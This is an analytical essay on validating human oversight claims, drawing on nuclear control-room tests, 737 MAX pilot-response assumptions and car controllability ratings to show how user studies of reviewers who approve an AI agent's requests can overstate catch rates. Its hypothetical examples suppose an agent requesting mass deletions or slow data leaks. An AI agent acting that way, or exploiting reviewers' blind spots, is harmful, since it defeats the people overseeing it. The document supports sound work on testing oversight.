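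When performance fails a criterion, O'Hara and Wachtel advise the team to consider whether the cause was the design, a flaw in the test or too small a sample. This is sensible advice, but a company under pressure will be tempted to blame the test or the sample. The people running the test should therefore have had no part in the design, though the NRC allows them to work for the same organisation as the designers.

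### Four kinds of validity

Even if every crew passes a test, the result is only evidence about performance in a simulator. O'Hara and colleagues set out the conditions for inferring from it how the plant will perform, using four kinds of validity adapted from research on experiments outside the laboratory. The last column applies each kind to the approval desk.

| Validity | Question | Threat in a control-room test | Threat in a test of AI reviewers |
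|---|---|---|---|
| System representation | Does the test resemble the real system, people and events? | Only senior operators take part | Engineers stand in for reviewers, or the requests include many that the filter would block |
| Performance representation | Do the measures capture what matters for safety? | Evaluators record the state of the plant but not the crew's understanding of it | The company counts dangerous requests refused but not sound ones |
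| Test design | Could the way the test was run explain the result? | The weakest crews get the hardest scenarios | Reviewers know that the study is about dangerous requests and read more carefully than usual |
| Statistical conclusion | Do the data support a prediction about real use? | A few crews pass narrowly | Reviewers catch 19 of 20, and the company writes 95% into its safety case |

For system representation, O'Hara and colleagues distinguish the parts of a system that stay constant, which a test should copy faithfully, from the parts that vary, which it should sample. In a nuclear plant, the control room and the physics of the reactor are constant, while the operators and the events vary. A test of the approval desk can likewise copy its screen. The AI agent is also part of the equipment, but it makes more sense to sample it, because its requests differ from day to day and a new version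 may change them altogether. O'Hara and colleagues also list changes in the operator population after the test, such as new qualification rules, as a threat to validity. At the desk, a software update could have a similar effect overnight.

Measuring performance can change it. If an evaluator stops a scenario to ask what the pressure is doing, the crew may start watching the pressure. Likewise, if a study asks reviewers after every approval how sure they are that the request was safe, it gives them a second look that they wouldn't get at work.

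O'Hara and colleagues insist that the statistical analysis start from the assumption that performance is unacceptable and require the data to overturn it. If the company instead assumed that the crews were good enough unless the test proved otherwise, it would gain by testing less, because a small, badly run test would seldom prove that they weren't. The same choice faces anyone who tests AI reviewers. With only five requests, a test can easily find no evidence that reviewers miss dangerous ones.

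### What practitioners admit

O'Hara and colleagues acknowledge that operators pay closer attention in a simulator exercise because they know that something out of the ordinary is likely. In a real plant, a crew may go months without a serious problem. Simulator exercises are therefore better at testing whether crews can diagnose a problem and act on it than whether they will notice it during an uneventful shift.

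This matters more for the reviewers at the approval desk, who have no alarm to alert them. Most of their job is noticing problems, and a test like this would overstate their performance most at that step.

A simulator also removes the drawbacks of being cautious. In 1985 an operator at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did not start a method of emergency cooling that the procedures called for. It would have released radioactive water into the containment building and required a long shutdown for cleaning. Nobody has to clean up after a simulated release, so a crew in a test may follow the procedure more readily than one that has to answer for lost production. Operators under observation may also avoid risks that they would take on an ordinary shift. Tests also largely leave out safety culture and other organisational influences.

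A validation spreads its crews over many different emergencies, which leaves little data on any one of them. Averages can also mislead, because two crews may keep the plant safe by different and equally acceptable methods. O'Hara and Wachtel conclude that rigorous statistical analysis is difficult, and suggest combining statistics with qualitative judgement.

Suppose that one crew in ten would fail a certain task, and that six crews attempt it once each. The chance that all six succeed is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A company could therefore run the test perfectly and see no failures, even if the true failure rate were ten times the 1 in 100 assumed in its risk model. Validation can show that an action is possible in the time available and expose a serious design flaw, but it cannot confirm a low failure rate.

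People who run these tests disagree about how much testing is enough. The NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), the record of the 2015 workshop, includes a keynote by John O'Hara, the lead writer of the 1997 report. He lists questions the industry had raised, such as how many scenarios to use, how to set pass marks for mental states like awareness, and what to conclude when measures and scenarios give mixed results. He notes that the NRC's criteria had been updated since 1997 without further research on the method.

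Boring and Lau (2015) are blunter in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, writing that regulation requires conclusive results about operators but the methods may not always be able to produce them. They find the NRC's guidance flexible but lacking conclusive acceptance criteria. Their criticism comes from within the field, since Boring worked at Idaho National Laboratory, where researchers had by then run nine simulator studies with licensed operators to support control-room upgrades.

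### Can several measures make up for few crews?

The usual reply is that a validation doesn't depend on a single count of passes and failures. The measures support each other if the plant stayed within its limits and the crew acted early, understood the situation accurately and had a moderate workload. The NRC asks companies to check for this agreement and explain any mismatch. Where samples are too small for statistics, O'Hara and Wachtel would check whether the results, given their spread, clear the pass mark by a wide enough margin.

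This argument is somewhat persuasive. Suppose crews have 20 minutes to start cooling, and six crews take between 6 and 9 minutes. Those times are better evidence than knowing only that all six passed, because no crew came close to failing. If the crews' awareness was also good, their speed was probably not luck.

But all these measures come from the same six crews. If one crew in ten would misread the plant, more than half of six-crew tests would include no such crew, and every measure in those tests could look good. Agreement between measures therefore protects much more against a faulty measure than against testing too few crews.

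Margins also give better warning of some failures than others. A crew at risk of acting too late will usually show it by acting slowly. A reviewer who overlooks a dangerous request may approve it quickly and confidently, so her other results give no warning. A company testing its reviewers therefore has little substitute for counting misses. This is easier for a company than for a nuclear plant, where a crew may need a whole session for one emergency.

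Combining different methods addresses the problem of small samples better than combining different measures within one test. O'Hara and colleagues treat validation as one source of evidence alongside design analysis, checks against guidelines, tests of the finished plant and operating experience. Each source has its own biases, so an error that affects one need not affect the others. Boring and Lau propose collecting such evidence from early in the design and bringing it together in a safety case. The case needs to state what each source can support, because even a lot of good evidence about screen layout does not show how often people catch failures.

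### Testing earlier, and in proportion to risk

A test at the end of a project finds problems when they are hardest to fix. In his paper for the NEA workshop, Trueba Alonso describes validations squeezed between construction deadlines, with important recommendations coming so late that acting on them could disrupt the budget and schedule. He recommends partial validations during the design, so that the final test doesn't have to examine every component. The designers of two large reactors, the APWR and the APR1400, validated in phases. In the keynote, O'Hara says phased validation also helps the regulator, since problems found early are easier to correct, but warns that somebody then has to combine results from different versions of the design.

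The NRC does not require full validation of every small change, which would be impractical. A modification needs validation if it may change the operators' tasks, make them more demanding or interfere with other displays and procedures. A minor change with little effect on workload or error may not need it. Trueba Alonso criticises the practice of validating only changes to safety systems, because a change elsewhere can still alter what operators do. Part 53, the NRC's newer framework for licensing advanced reactors, goes further in matching scrutiny to risk. Advanced reactors also raise new questions for testing, such as whether one crew can monitor several small reactors at once.

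For AI, the NRC's criterion is more useful than the size of the change. Even an update that a company calls routine changes the reviewers' task if the agent now writes longer requests or explains them more persuasively, and the reviewers' old catch rate may no longer hold.

Once a plant is running, the NRC expects the company to monitor whether the validation's conclusions still hold and whether operators have kept their skills, but not to repeat the full validation at intervals. That is reasonable for a control room that changes only through planned modifications. There is much less reason to rely on the first test of an approval desk when its AI agent changes every few months.

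## How aviation and car makers test pilots' and drivers' responses

Aircraft and car makers assume that pilots or drivers will recognise a fault and correct it in time, and this assumption lowers the safety requirements for the equipment that might fail. They start relying on people much earlier in the design than the nuclear industry does with its control-room tests. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, showed what can happen when such an assumption is wrong.

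### How an assumed response lowers a hazard's rating

Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new airliner, the manufacturer works out how each system could fail and rates the consequences as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be. On the scale commonly used for airliners, a major failure must occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. The airliner must also be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.

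A fault's severity rating depends on what the manufacturer assumes the pilots will do. Suppose a fault pushes the aircraft's nose down, and the aircraft will crash unless someone corrects it. If the manufacturer assumes that the pilots will correct it within seconds, the assumed consequence is only a heavier workload for the crew, and the rating falls from catastrophic to major. The equipment is then allowed to fail 10,000 times as often.

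This assumes that pilots are very reliable. If the fault can happen once in 100,000 hours but the crash only once in a billion, pilots can fail to prevent the crash no more than 1 time in 10,000. Chemical plants typically assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm 1 time in 10. Airline pilots train more and may get stronger cues, but the difference is a thousandfold, and a rating of "major" doesn't show it.

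### What Boeing assumed and what the crews faced

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. It acted when either of two sensors showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the risk of MCAS acting when it shouldn't. Boeing rated this hazard as "major" in normal flight, reasoning that pilots would easily recognise the stabilizer's movement, could hold the aircraft level with the controls, and would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer if the movement continued. That procedure includes switching off the electric motor that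 moves the stabilizer.

Boeing tested pilots' responses to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers triggered the movement directly instead of simulating the sensor failure that could cause it. So the pilots didn't feel the control column shake to warn of a stall or see alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, as they would with a false sensor reading.

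Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In each case a sensor gave a false high reading, and the control column was already shaking when the MCAS software first acted. The Lion Air crew countered the software more than 20 times in six minutes. The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabilizer motor, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest the motor was back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS acted once more.

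A different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They switched the motor off, switched it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and landed safely. According to the NTSB, the crews on all three flights responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights can't establish a failure rate, but if pilots failed only 1 time in 10,000, the chance of two failures in three encounters would be about 3 in 100 million.

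### Where the four seconds came from

The FAA's guidance on response times came from test flying. A test pilot knows when engineers are about to introduce a fault and could correct it at once, so the pilot deliberately waits for as long as a pilot who wasn't expecting it would need. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a review for the FAA by the US government's Volpe transportation research centre, gives the delays for autopilot faults as three seconds during climb, cruise and descent, and one second during phases such as the approach, when the crew should be watching closely. The delay starts once the pilot has recognised the fault, and the guidance allows at least another second for that recognition.

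*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), written for the General Aviation Manufacturers Association by specialists from aircraft and avionics companies, cites an international panel of regulators that examined the MAX's certification. The panel observed that manufacturers seemed to design aircraft on the assumption that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. They had to specifically justify the recognition time only if they assumed it was less than one second. The panel found no studies to support the FAA's figures. It also pointed out that a test pilot who knows which fault is coming differs greatly from an airline pilot on an ordinary flight.

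Before 2019, FAA guidance allowed a manufacturer to assume that pilots would respond correctly, with little direct evidence about pilots. The manufacturer could base this assumption partly on showing that the controls and warnings were designed to minimise crew errors. This weakness was known by 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry, quoted by the NTSB, found no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design and called the existing qualitative methods not "very satisfactory".

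### The recommendations of 2019 and the law of 2020

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX, considering every alert that could accompany a fault, and to require the same of other airliner manufacturers wherever they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations concerned cockpit systems that would show pilots which action to take first when several alerts occur at once.

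Section 44743 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Pilot training requirements*, bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended type of airliner unless the manufacturer has accounted for realistic pilot response times. The assumed times must take account of the scientific consensus among human factors experts and be based on test data, analysis or other technical validation, so a manufacturer may rely on analysis without testing pilots. Congress passed the law in December 2020, and it covers aircraft with at least 30 passenger seats and their cargo versions.

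However, this duty starts only on the day after the FAA issues the regulations it judges necessary to carry out the recommendations of an expert review of pilot-response assumptions. The same act required the FAA to begin that review within 30 days and report the results to Congress, but set no deadline for the regulations.

The main FAA rule on safety assessments since then doesn't appear to be the trigger. The FAA issued *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024, under its general authority over aviation safety. The rule mainly concerns hidden equipment failures and consistent criteria across systems, and the NTSB recommendations it lists as addressed date from 1999, 2002 and 2014. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), has sections on justifying assumptions and on flightcrew action, but manufacturers need not follow the acceptable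 means of compliance it describes. Neither document shows that the duty on response times has come into force.

Since 27 December 2022, Congress has barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without an alerting system that separates warnings from lesser messages and helps the crew prioritise. The ban exempted applications made before the act.

### What researchers have measured

In February 2021, Abbott told an advisory committee that the FAA was starting a literature review on how quickly pilots respond to alerts (*FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*, 2021). Volpe published that review, by Chandra and colleagues, in 2023 and another the following year (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, *Human Factors Information and Processes*, 2024). The researchers found little usable data on pilots' response times, partly because manufacturers rarely publish what they collect, and the studies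 they did find differ widely.

| Situation in the simulator | Response time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An alert that requires immediate action | 8 to 11 seconds: 2–3 to detect it, 5–6 to decide and 1–2 to start acting | Cardosi and colleagues |
| An early version of a collision warning | 1 to 7 seconds | Cardosi and colleagues |
| A later version, with a 40-second advance notice and several warnings per session | Under 2 seconds | Cardosi and colleagues |
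| The autopilot unexpectedly levels off during a descent | 18 seconds on average, among the 7 of 16 pilots who responded correctly | Cardosi and colleagues |
| The trim motor runs away in a small aircraft | 10.5 seconds on average to a first action, then 35.4 to the full remedy | Chandra and colleagues |

Responding even to the ordinary alert in the first row takes at least twice the assumed four seconds. The two collision-warning results show how much faster people respond when they are prepared, but the later study provided both advance notice and practice, so their effects can't be separated. Both results also come from simulators, and pilots do not always comply with these warnings on real flights.

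The 18-second average response to the autopilot surprise covers only the seven pilots who worked out what was happening. The other nine never did, so a safety case that quoted only the average would make the result look better than it was. When the researchers added cues that pointed to the conflict between the pilot's settings and the autopilot, every pilot responded appropriately, and faster. All of these pilots came from a French aerospace school and their experience with automation varied widely, so the improvement from the cues is more informative than the 7 out of 16, which is a poor estimate for airline crews.

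Some pilots take much longer than average to deal with a runaway trim. In a simulator study of 25 general aviation pilots, only one acted within three seconds. The complete remedy was to pull a circuit breaker, which pilots did between 4.9 and 109.7 seconds after their first action, with an average of 35.4 seconds. A designer who allowed 40 seconds for this step would cover the average but could still lose the aircraft flown by the slowest pilots.

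A fast first action can also be inadequate. Chandra and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which pilots responded to ground-proximity alerts within about five seconds, but pulled up too slowly and too gently to survive many of the encounters. A test that measured only the time to the first control movement would have counted these responses as successes.

Another study they cite, from 2005, included a failure similar to the one in the MAX accidents. An experimenter sat 16 Boeing 737 airline pilots in front of a poster of the cockpit and described the signs of five failures, including a runaway stabilizer. The pilots thought the study was about designing alerts, so they hadn't reviewed their emergency procedures. They had trouble identifying the failures and choosing the right procedure, and some skipped steps or did them in the wrong order. A poster lacks the physical cues of a real cockpit,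 which may have made diagnosis harder. But the pilots were also under no stress, and they still struggled with a procedure that Boeing later assumed crews would follow.

### Which pilots count as representative

Cardosi and colleagues argue that professional test pilots are not the best predictors of how ordinary pilots will behave, because experts diagnose problems differently. The FAA's tests for pilot training requirements usually involve only two or three crews besides FAA pilots, so the choice of crews can skew the results in either direction.

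The 2020 act requires manufacturers to include pilots from American and foreign airlines, with varying levels of experience, in their tests. FAA staff whom Cardosi and colleagues interviewed welcomed airline pilots but had doubts about foreign ones. Poor results from foreign pilots are harder to interpret because the FAA doesn't control their training, some cultures discourage people from admitting difficulty, and pilots working in a second language can take longer with emergency handbooks.

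Including second-language pilots can make it harder to find the cause of a failure, but that is a weak reason to leave them out of tests. The manufacturer sells the aircraft to their airlines, and both 737 MAX accidents happened to airlines outside the US. If these pilots need more time to respond, the response-time claim has to cover them. Testing a more varied group requires more participants, but results from a narrow group can only support a claim about that group.

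Cardosi and colleagues also warn against giving pilots an estimated failure rate, as engineers do for components. Pilots vary with training, fatigue and context, and the manufacturers interviewed in another study did not want such rates. The warning makes sense for a general figure carried over from one group or situation to another, but it is a less convincing reason to have no figure at all, because rating a hazard as major already implies one. A measured rate, reported with the conditions it was measured under, can at least be corrected.

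### What manufacturers propose

GAMA's specialists accept most of the criticism of the four-second assumption. They recommend that industry develop separate methods for documenting and validating assumptions about crews, demonstrating realistic response times, and choosing representative pilots. Companies could still start from a standard response time, but they would have to validate it under realistic conditions, including surprise. They should also test the response alone and together with other cockpit systems, including unchanged ones, because a fault in one system may set off alerts in another. Such testing would have exposed the gap in Boeing's simulator tests.

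They also want more testing for critical tasks and for novel or complex designs. This is sensible, provided that the company doesn't use the assumed response to decide that the task isn't critical. Boeing's rating of "major" already assumed a timely pilot response. If a company uses a rating like that to decide how thoroughly to test the response, an optimistic assumption is less likely to be checked.

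GAMA would leave developing these methods largely to industry, which has the simulators and the data. GAMA's members would also bear the cost of strict methods, so regulators have reason to examine the pass marks themselves. The NRC requires a company to submit its actual scenarios and criteria in advance, and that rule would work well here.

### Controllability in cars

Carmakers make the driver's contribution more explicit. Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the driving situation arises) and controllability. Controllability is the ability of the people involved, usually the driver, to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

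| Class | Meaning | Share of drivers who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The three ratings together set the safety integrity level, from A to D, which determines how rigorously the company must develop the system. A fault that could kill somebody in a common driving situation gets level D if it is rated C3, level C if it is rated C2, and level B if it is rated C1. As in aviation, the requirements for the system are less strict when people are expected to be able to handle its failure.

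The evidence for a C2 rating often comes from a test with 20 drivers. The RESPONSE 3 code of practice for driver assistance systems, published in 2006 by a European project involving carmakers, describes the method, and ISO 26262 refers to it. The drivers should be ordinary people who know no more about the system than a future customer would. The team sets the pass criterion, triggers the fault and records whether each driver controls the situation. If all 20 pass, the company may claim with 95% confidence that at least 85% of drivers would control it.

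Suppose a share *p* of all drivers would pass, and the test uses 20 drivers chosen independently. The chance that all 20 pass is *p*²⁰. If only 85% of drivers could control the fault, that chance would be about 3.9%. The limit, where the chance is 5%, is *p* = 0.861, which rounds down to the 85% in the code. If one of the 20 drivers fails, the result supports a pass rate of only about 78%.

The result does not reach the 90% that defines C2. Showing 90% with the same confidence would take 29 drivers without a failure. ISO 26262 still accepts 20 out of 20 as suitable evidence for C2, as one part of an engineering judgement. C1, the strongest claim about drivers, would take 299 passes in a row. The standard notes that such a test may not be feasible, so this is the claim a company is least likely to test directly.

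### What 20 drivers leave unproved

A perfect result from 20 drivers is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% among all drivers. If 5% of drivers would lose control, all 20 would still pass more than a third of the time. The drivers the sample misses may share a weakness, such as slow reactions or a habit of braking when they should steer.

The 95% confidence also applies only to the kind of driver and the situation tested. If twenty alert volunteers all pass on a dry test track, the result provides no evidence about drowsy drivers. ISO 26262 excludes drowsy drivers by having engineers assume, when they rate controllability, that the driver is fit to drive, holds a licence and obeys the law.

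Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of drivers on the road are drowsy, and that 60% of drowsy drivers but only 1% of alert drivers would fail to control a certain fault. Nearly 4% of all drivers would fail, which is still well within C2, but about three-quarters of the failures would come from the drowsy drivers, whom the test left out. Leaving them out matters more when the system itself makes drivers more likely to be drowsy, which is why disputes over partial automation often concern how well the car checks that the driver is watching.

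A driver who has just experienced a sudden steering fault will expect the next one, so each driver yields only one surprised response. Testing 20 drivers once each would therefore give much stronger evidence than testing one driver 20 times or five drivers four times each. Cardosi and colleagues also cite a review of driver reactions which concluded that no single response time, however adjusted, will ever apply to all drivers.

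### Time in a claim about AI reviewers

A response-time claim for somebody supervising AI should state the share of people who take the correct action within a limit, and count everybody who never responds as a failure. An average can hide slow responses. Suppose the approval desk's reviewers could recognise 97 of every 100 dangerous requests with unlimited time, taking 50 seconds on average for 87 of them and four minutes each for the other 10. The overall average is about 70 seconds, well inside the two minutes allowed, but the reviewers would catch at most 87% of dangerous requests within that limit.

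Reviewers may well take longest on the dangerous requests. Cardosi and colleagues report that pilots take longer to diagnose unusual and complex events, and a dangerous request is unusual among 2,000. A company that sets the time limit from its reviewers' speed on routine requests will therefore give them too little time for the dangerous ones.

As in a control-room test, the participants should be the staff who do the job, and they shouldn't know what is coming. If the agent's failure would normally produce several error messages or a queue of stalled jobs, the test should include them, because they take up the reviewer's attention, as the stick shaker took up the pilots'.

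An aircraft keeps descending while the pilot thinks, but a request at the approval desk can wait. If the system holds every undecided request, a slow reviewer delays the company's work but doesn't harm its customers. If it accepts a request after two minutes without an answer, every slow response becomes a miss. An operator who has to interrupt a running agent is in a position more like the pilot's, so the safety case's claim about her needs a deadline based on how quickly the agent can do damage.

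## Designing a user study and choosing its size

In a user study of a human backstop claim, participants review the AI system's work while researchers count how many known failures the participants stop. The study needs many sound items because participants should behave as they would on an ordinary working day, when they expect nothing to go wrong. It also needs many failures to prove a high catch rate. Much of the difficulty in designing the study comes from needing both.

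### Recruiting reviewers and rebuilding their job

As with control-room crews, the participants should be the people who do the job. For medical devices such as infusion pumps, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asks manufacturers to recruit participants who represent the intended users and to exclude their own employees, unless every user works for the manufacturer. Reviewers at the approval desk are company staff, so that exception covers them, but the reason for excluding employees still applies. Nobody who built the agent, wrote the filter or will be held responsible for the result should take part.

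The FDA treats groups with different skills or tasks as separate populations. If contractors with a shorter training course cover the desk at night, a good result from the day staff doesn't show that the contractors would do well. Participants' training also has to match what the actual reviewers receive. Because people forget what they learn, the FDA recommends leaving time between training and testing, sometimes an hour and sometimes a day or more. A reviewer who has just taken a course on dangerous requests will probably do better than one who took it months ago.

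The study then has to reproduce the work, with the same screen, customer files, queue of 160 requests a day, and two minutes for each request. Any extra help, such as a checklist that the desk doesn't have, makes the result too good, and extra questions can do the same. *In the Loop* (Werfelman, 2014) describes a US government simulator study in which pilots rated their own workload during the flight. Their memories would have been less accurate afterwards, so the researchers accepted that the ratings might make the flight seem less real and add to the workload they were measuring. A study of reviewers can usually avoid this trade-off by leaving questions until the end, since the desk's log already records every decision and its time.

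Short sessions also make reviewers look better than they would over a full shift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that people missed the rarer targets mainly because their minds wandered. According to *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, which concerns radiologists, detection declines more steeply over a session when items arrive quickly, the signs are faint and the task demands more memory. The desk's work fits that description fairly well, so participants should work whole shifts.

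### Choosing the failures

The failures should come from the hazard analysis, the company's list of what could go wrong and how badly. Engineers who make up examples will tend to write ones that are easy to think of, which reviewers may also find easy to spot. Each candidate failure should first go through the automated filter, because the claim covers only the requests the filter lets through. The FDA also wants the test to include rare situations where a mistake could cause serious harm.

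The study should also include silent failures. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, separates errors present in a document, such as an invented citation, from omissions, such as a controlling court decision the draft never mentions. A lawyer can check a citation against a database, but nothing in the draft shows that a case is missing, so she can find it only by redoing the research.

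The approval desk could face the same problem. Suppose the agent asks to delete 4,000 customer records after trying to copy them to an archive, but the copying failed without an error message. The command and the list of records look exactly as they would if the copy existed. A reviewer can catch this only by opening the archive, and few people do that 160 times a day. The study should include such a request even if the company feels it is unfair to reviewers, because the safety case counts on them to stop it, and the results should show whether they can. Omissions are not always harder to catch than visible errors, though. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of each type of error.

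The mix of failures matters as much as their number. Suppose reviewers catch all 59 dangerous requests in a test, 50 of them mass deletions and 9 slow leaks of records. This supports a 95% catch rate for that mix, by a calculation given below, but the 9 leaks alone support only about 72%. If leaks make up half of the dangerous requests that reach the desk, the 95% figure does not apply there. The company should therefore match the test's mix to the one it expects at the desk, or test enough of each kind of failure to report separate rates.

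### Keeping the participants from knowing too much

Participants who know the study is about dangerous requests will look for them. The researchers can truthfully tell participants that the study is about how people work at the desk, without saying which decisions they will count.

People are much better at spotting a danger when it has been named for them. In *How did I miss that?*, a laboratory study modelled on errors in radiology, people searched for some specific targets and for others defined only by a broad category. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific ones. Briefing reviewers to "watch for exports to outside addresses" turns a broad search into a specific one. The user study should include that briefing only if the desk's reviewers get it every morning.

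Bonuses have a similar effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal across targets. The title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* suggests that unpaid motivation may matter too. So a study shouldn't pay for each dangerous request caught unless the company does so at work.

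Feedback needs the same care. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both experts and novices adjusted how readily they reported abnormal blood cells based on how common the cells were, but only when they received feedback on their answers. Reviewers on the job seldom learn that they accepted a dangerous request. If participants get feedback after each decision, they will learn how often dangerous requests appear in the study and adjust to that rate.

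Practice rounds can cause the same problem. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and only short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback worked, though they also raised false alarms. A warm-up that includes several dangerous requests and gives the right answers would be much like one of these bursts, just before the test.

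The FDA also rules out asking participants to think aloud during a validation test, because people don't do that in real use.

### Why rare failures are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool in images cluttered with overlapping objects. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. People could look at each image for as long as they liked, so a time limit did not cause the misses. People who rarely find anything stop searching earlier and more often dismiss a doubtful object as harmless.

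The best evidence that professionals miss more when targets are rare comes from a Boston hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, inserted 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the hospital's breast screening over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported noticing an inserted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% missed in the clinic. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six radiologists.

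The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, and a miss there could not hurt a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory, but the opposite happened. They also explain why nobody can run an experiment that varies only prevalence. Radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% would need thousands of normal images.

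The effect also appears outside medicine. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data for AI missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. Pooling several people's labels reduced most errors, but in one experiment it didn't reduce misses when targets made up 10% of the items. More than half of the individual judgements of those targets were misses, so a majority vote didn't correct them.

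One in 2,000 requests at the approval desk is dangerous, which is 20 times rarer than the rarest targets in the 2005 experiment. The closest figure comes from a game that imitates airport screening. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. We can't assume the desk's reviewers would also catch 27%, because the players were not trained reviewers and the rare items may have been harder to recognise. The result is still a reason to doubt any catch rate from a test in which dangerous requests are common.

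### Studies that found a smaller effect

By contrast, according to *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, a collection of conference abstracts, eye-tracking studies of chest images found that radiologists' expectations about how many images were abnormal changed how long they looked but not how accurate they were. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest images, 15 of them abnormal, and led them to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal images. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* calculates from two studies by Reed and colleagues that radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal image when they expected the fewest abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected the most.

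In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) had ten radiologists search for three kinds of lesion that made up between 2% and 40% of cases. The radiologists missed the most common kind most often.

Some researchers conclude that a test can include a far higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic does. Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a news report on a study of radiologists' expectations, quotes the study's finding of "no evidence" that expectations affected expert skill. It adds that researchers could then design studies for the most statistical power per reader.

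That inference doesn't hold for the approval desk. The lowest abnormality rate that Reed and colleagues' radiologists expected was 30%, a hundred times the rate in breast screening, and half the images they saw were abnormal whatever rate they expected. Nakashima and colleagues tested rare lesions at a prevalence of 2%, but mixed them with common ones, so the radiologists kept finding lesions. If most of the effect appears only when danger of any kind is rare, a company could test its reviewers at 30% and at 50%, find no difference, and wrongly conclude that prevalence doesn't matter.

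Another defence of such tests relies on a measure that prevalence may not affect, the area under the ROC curve. This area measures how well a reader's ratings separate diseased images from healthy ones, whatever rating she requires before raising the alarm. *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007) re-analysed a study with 14 readers. As Evans and colleagues summarise this line of work, prevalence shifted the readers' confidence ratings but left the area unchanged. That is reassuring to somebody comparing two scanners, but a safety case relies on the catch rate at the threshold reviewers actually use, and that threshold can move while the area stays the same.

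The Boston results suggest that more than the threshold changed. False alarms were 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be chance. In the standard model of detection, a reader's suspicion follows a bell curve, with a higher average for cancers than for healthy images. If only the threshold had moved, that fall in false alarms would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, but the observed rate was 30%. The calculation is rough because it pools many radiologists, but it fits the idea that people also search less thoroughly when they are looking for rare things.

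### How many failures a test needs

The calculation behind carmakers' 20-driver test also gives the number of dangerous requests a company needs. If the reviewers' true catch rate is *c* and their results are independent, the chance that they catch all *n* requests is *cⁿ*. Setting this chance to 5%, so that mediocre reviewers seldom pass by luck, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(c)

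For a catch rate of 95%, that is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the test needs 59 dangerous requests, with none missed. Claims of 90% and 99% need 29 and 299 requests, the same numbers as with drivers.

At the natural rate of 1 in 2,000, the 59 dangerous requests would arrive among 118,000 requests. The five reviewers, working only on the test, would need about 148 working days, or seven months, to review them all. If the company allows for a single miss, it needs 93 dangerous requests and 186,000 requests in all, which would take nearly a year, and the agent will probably have changed by then.

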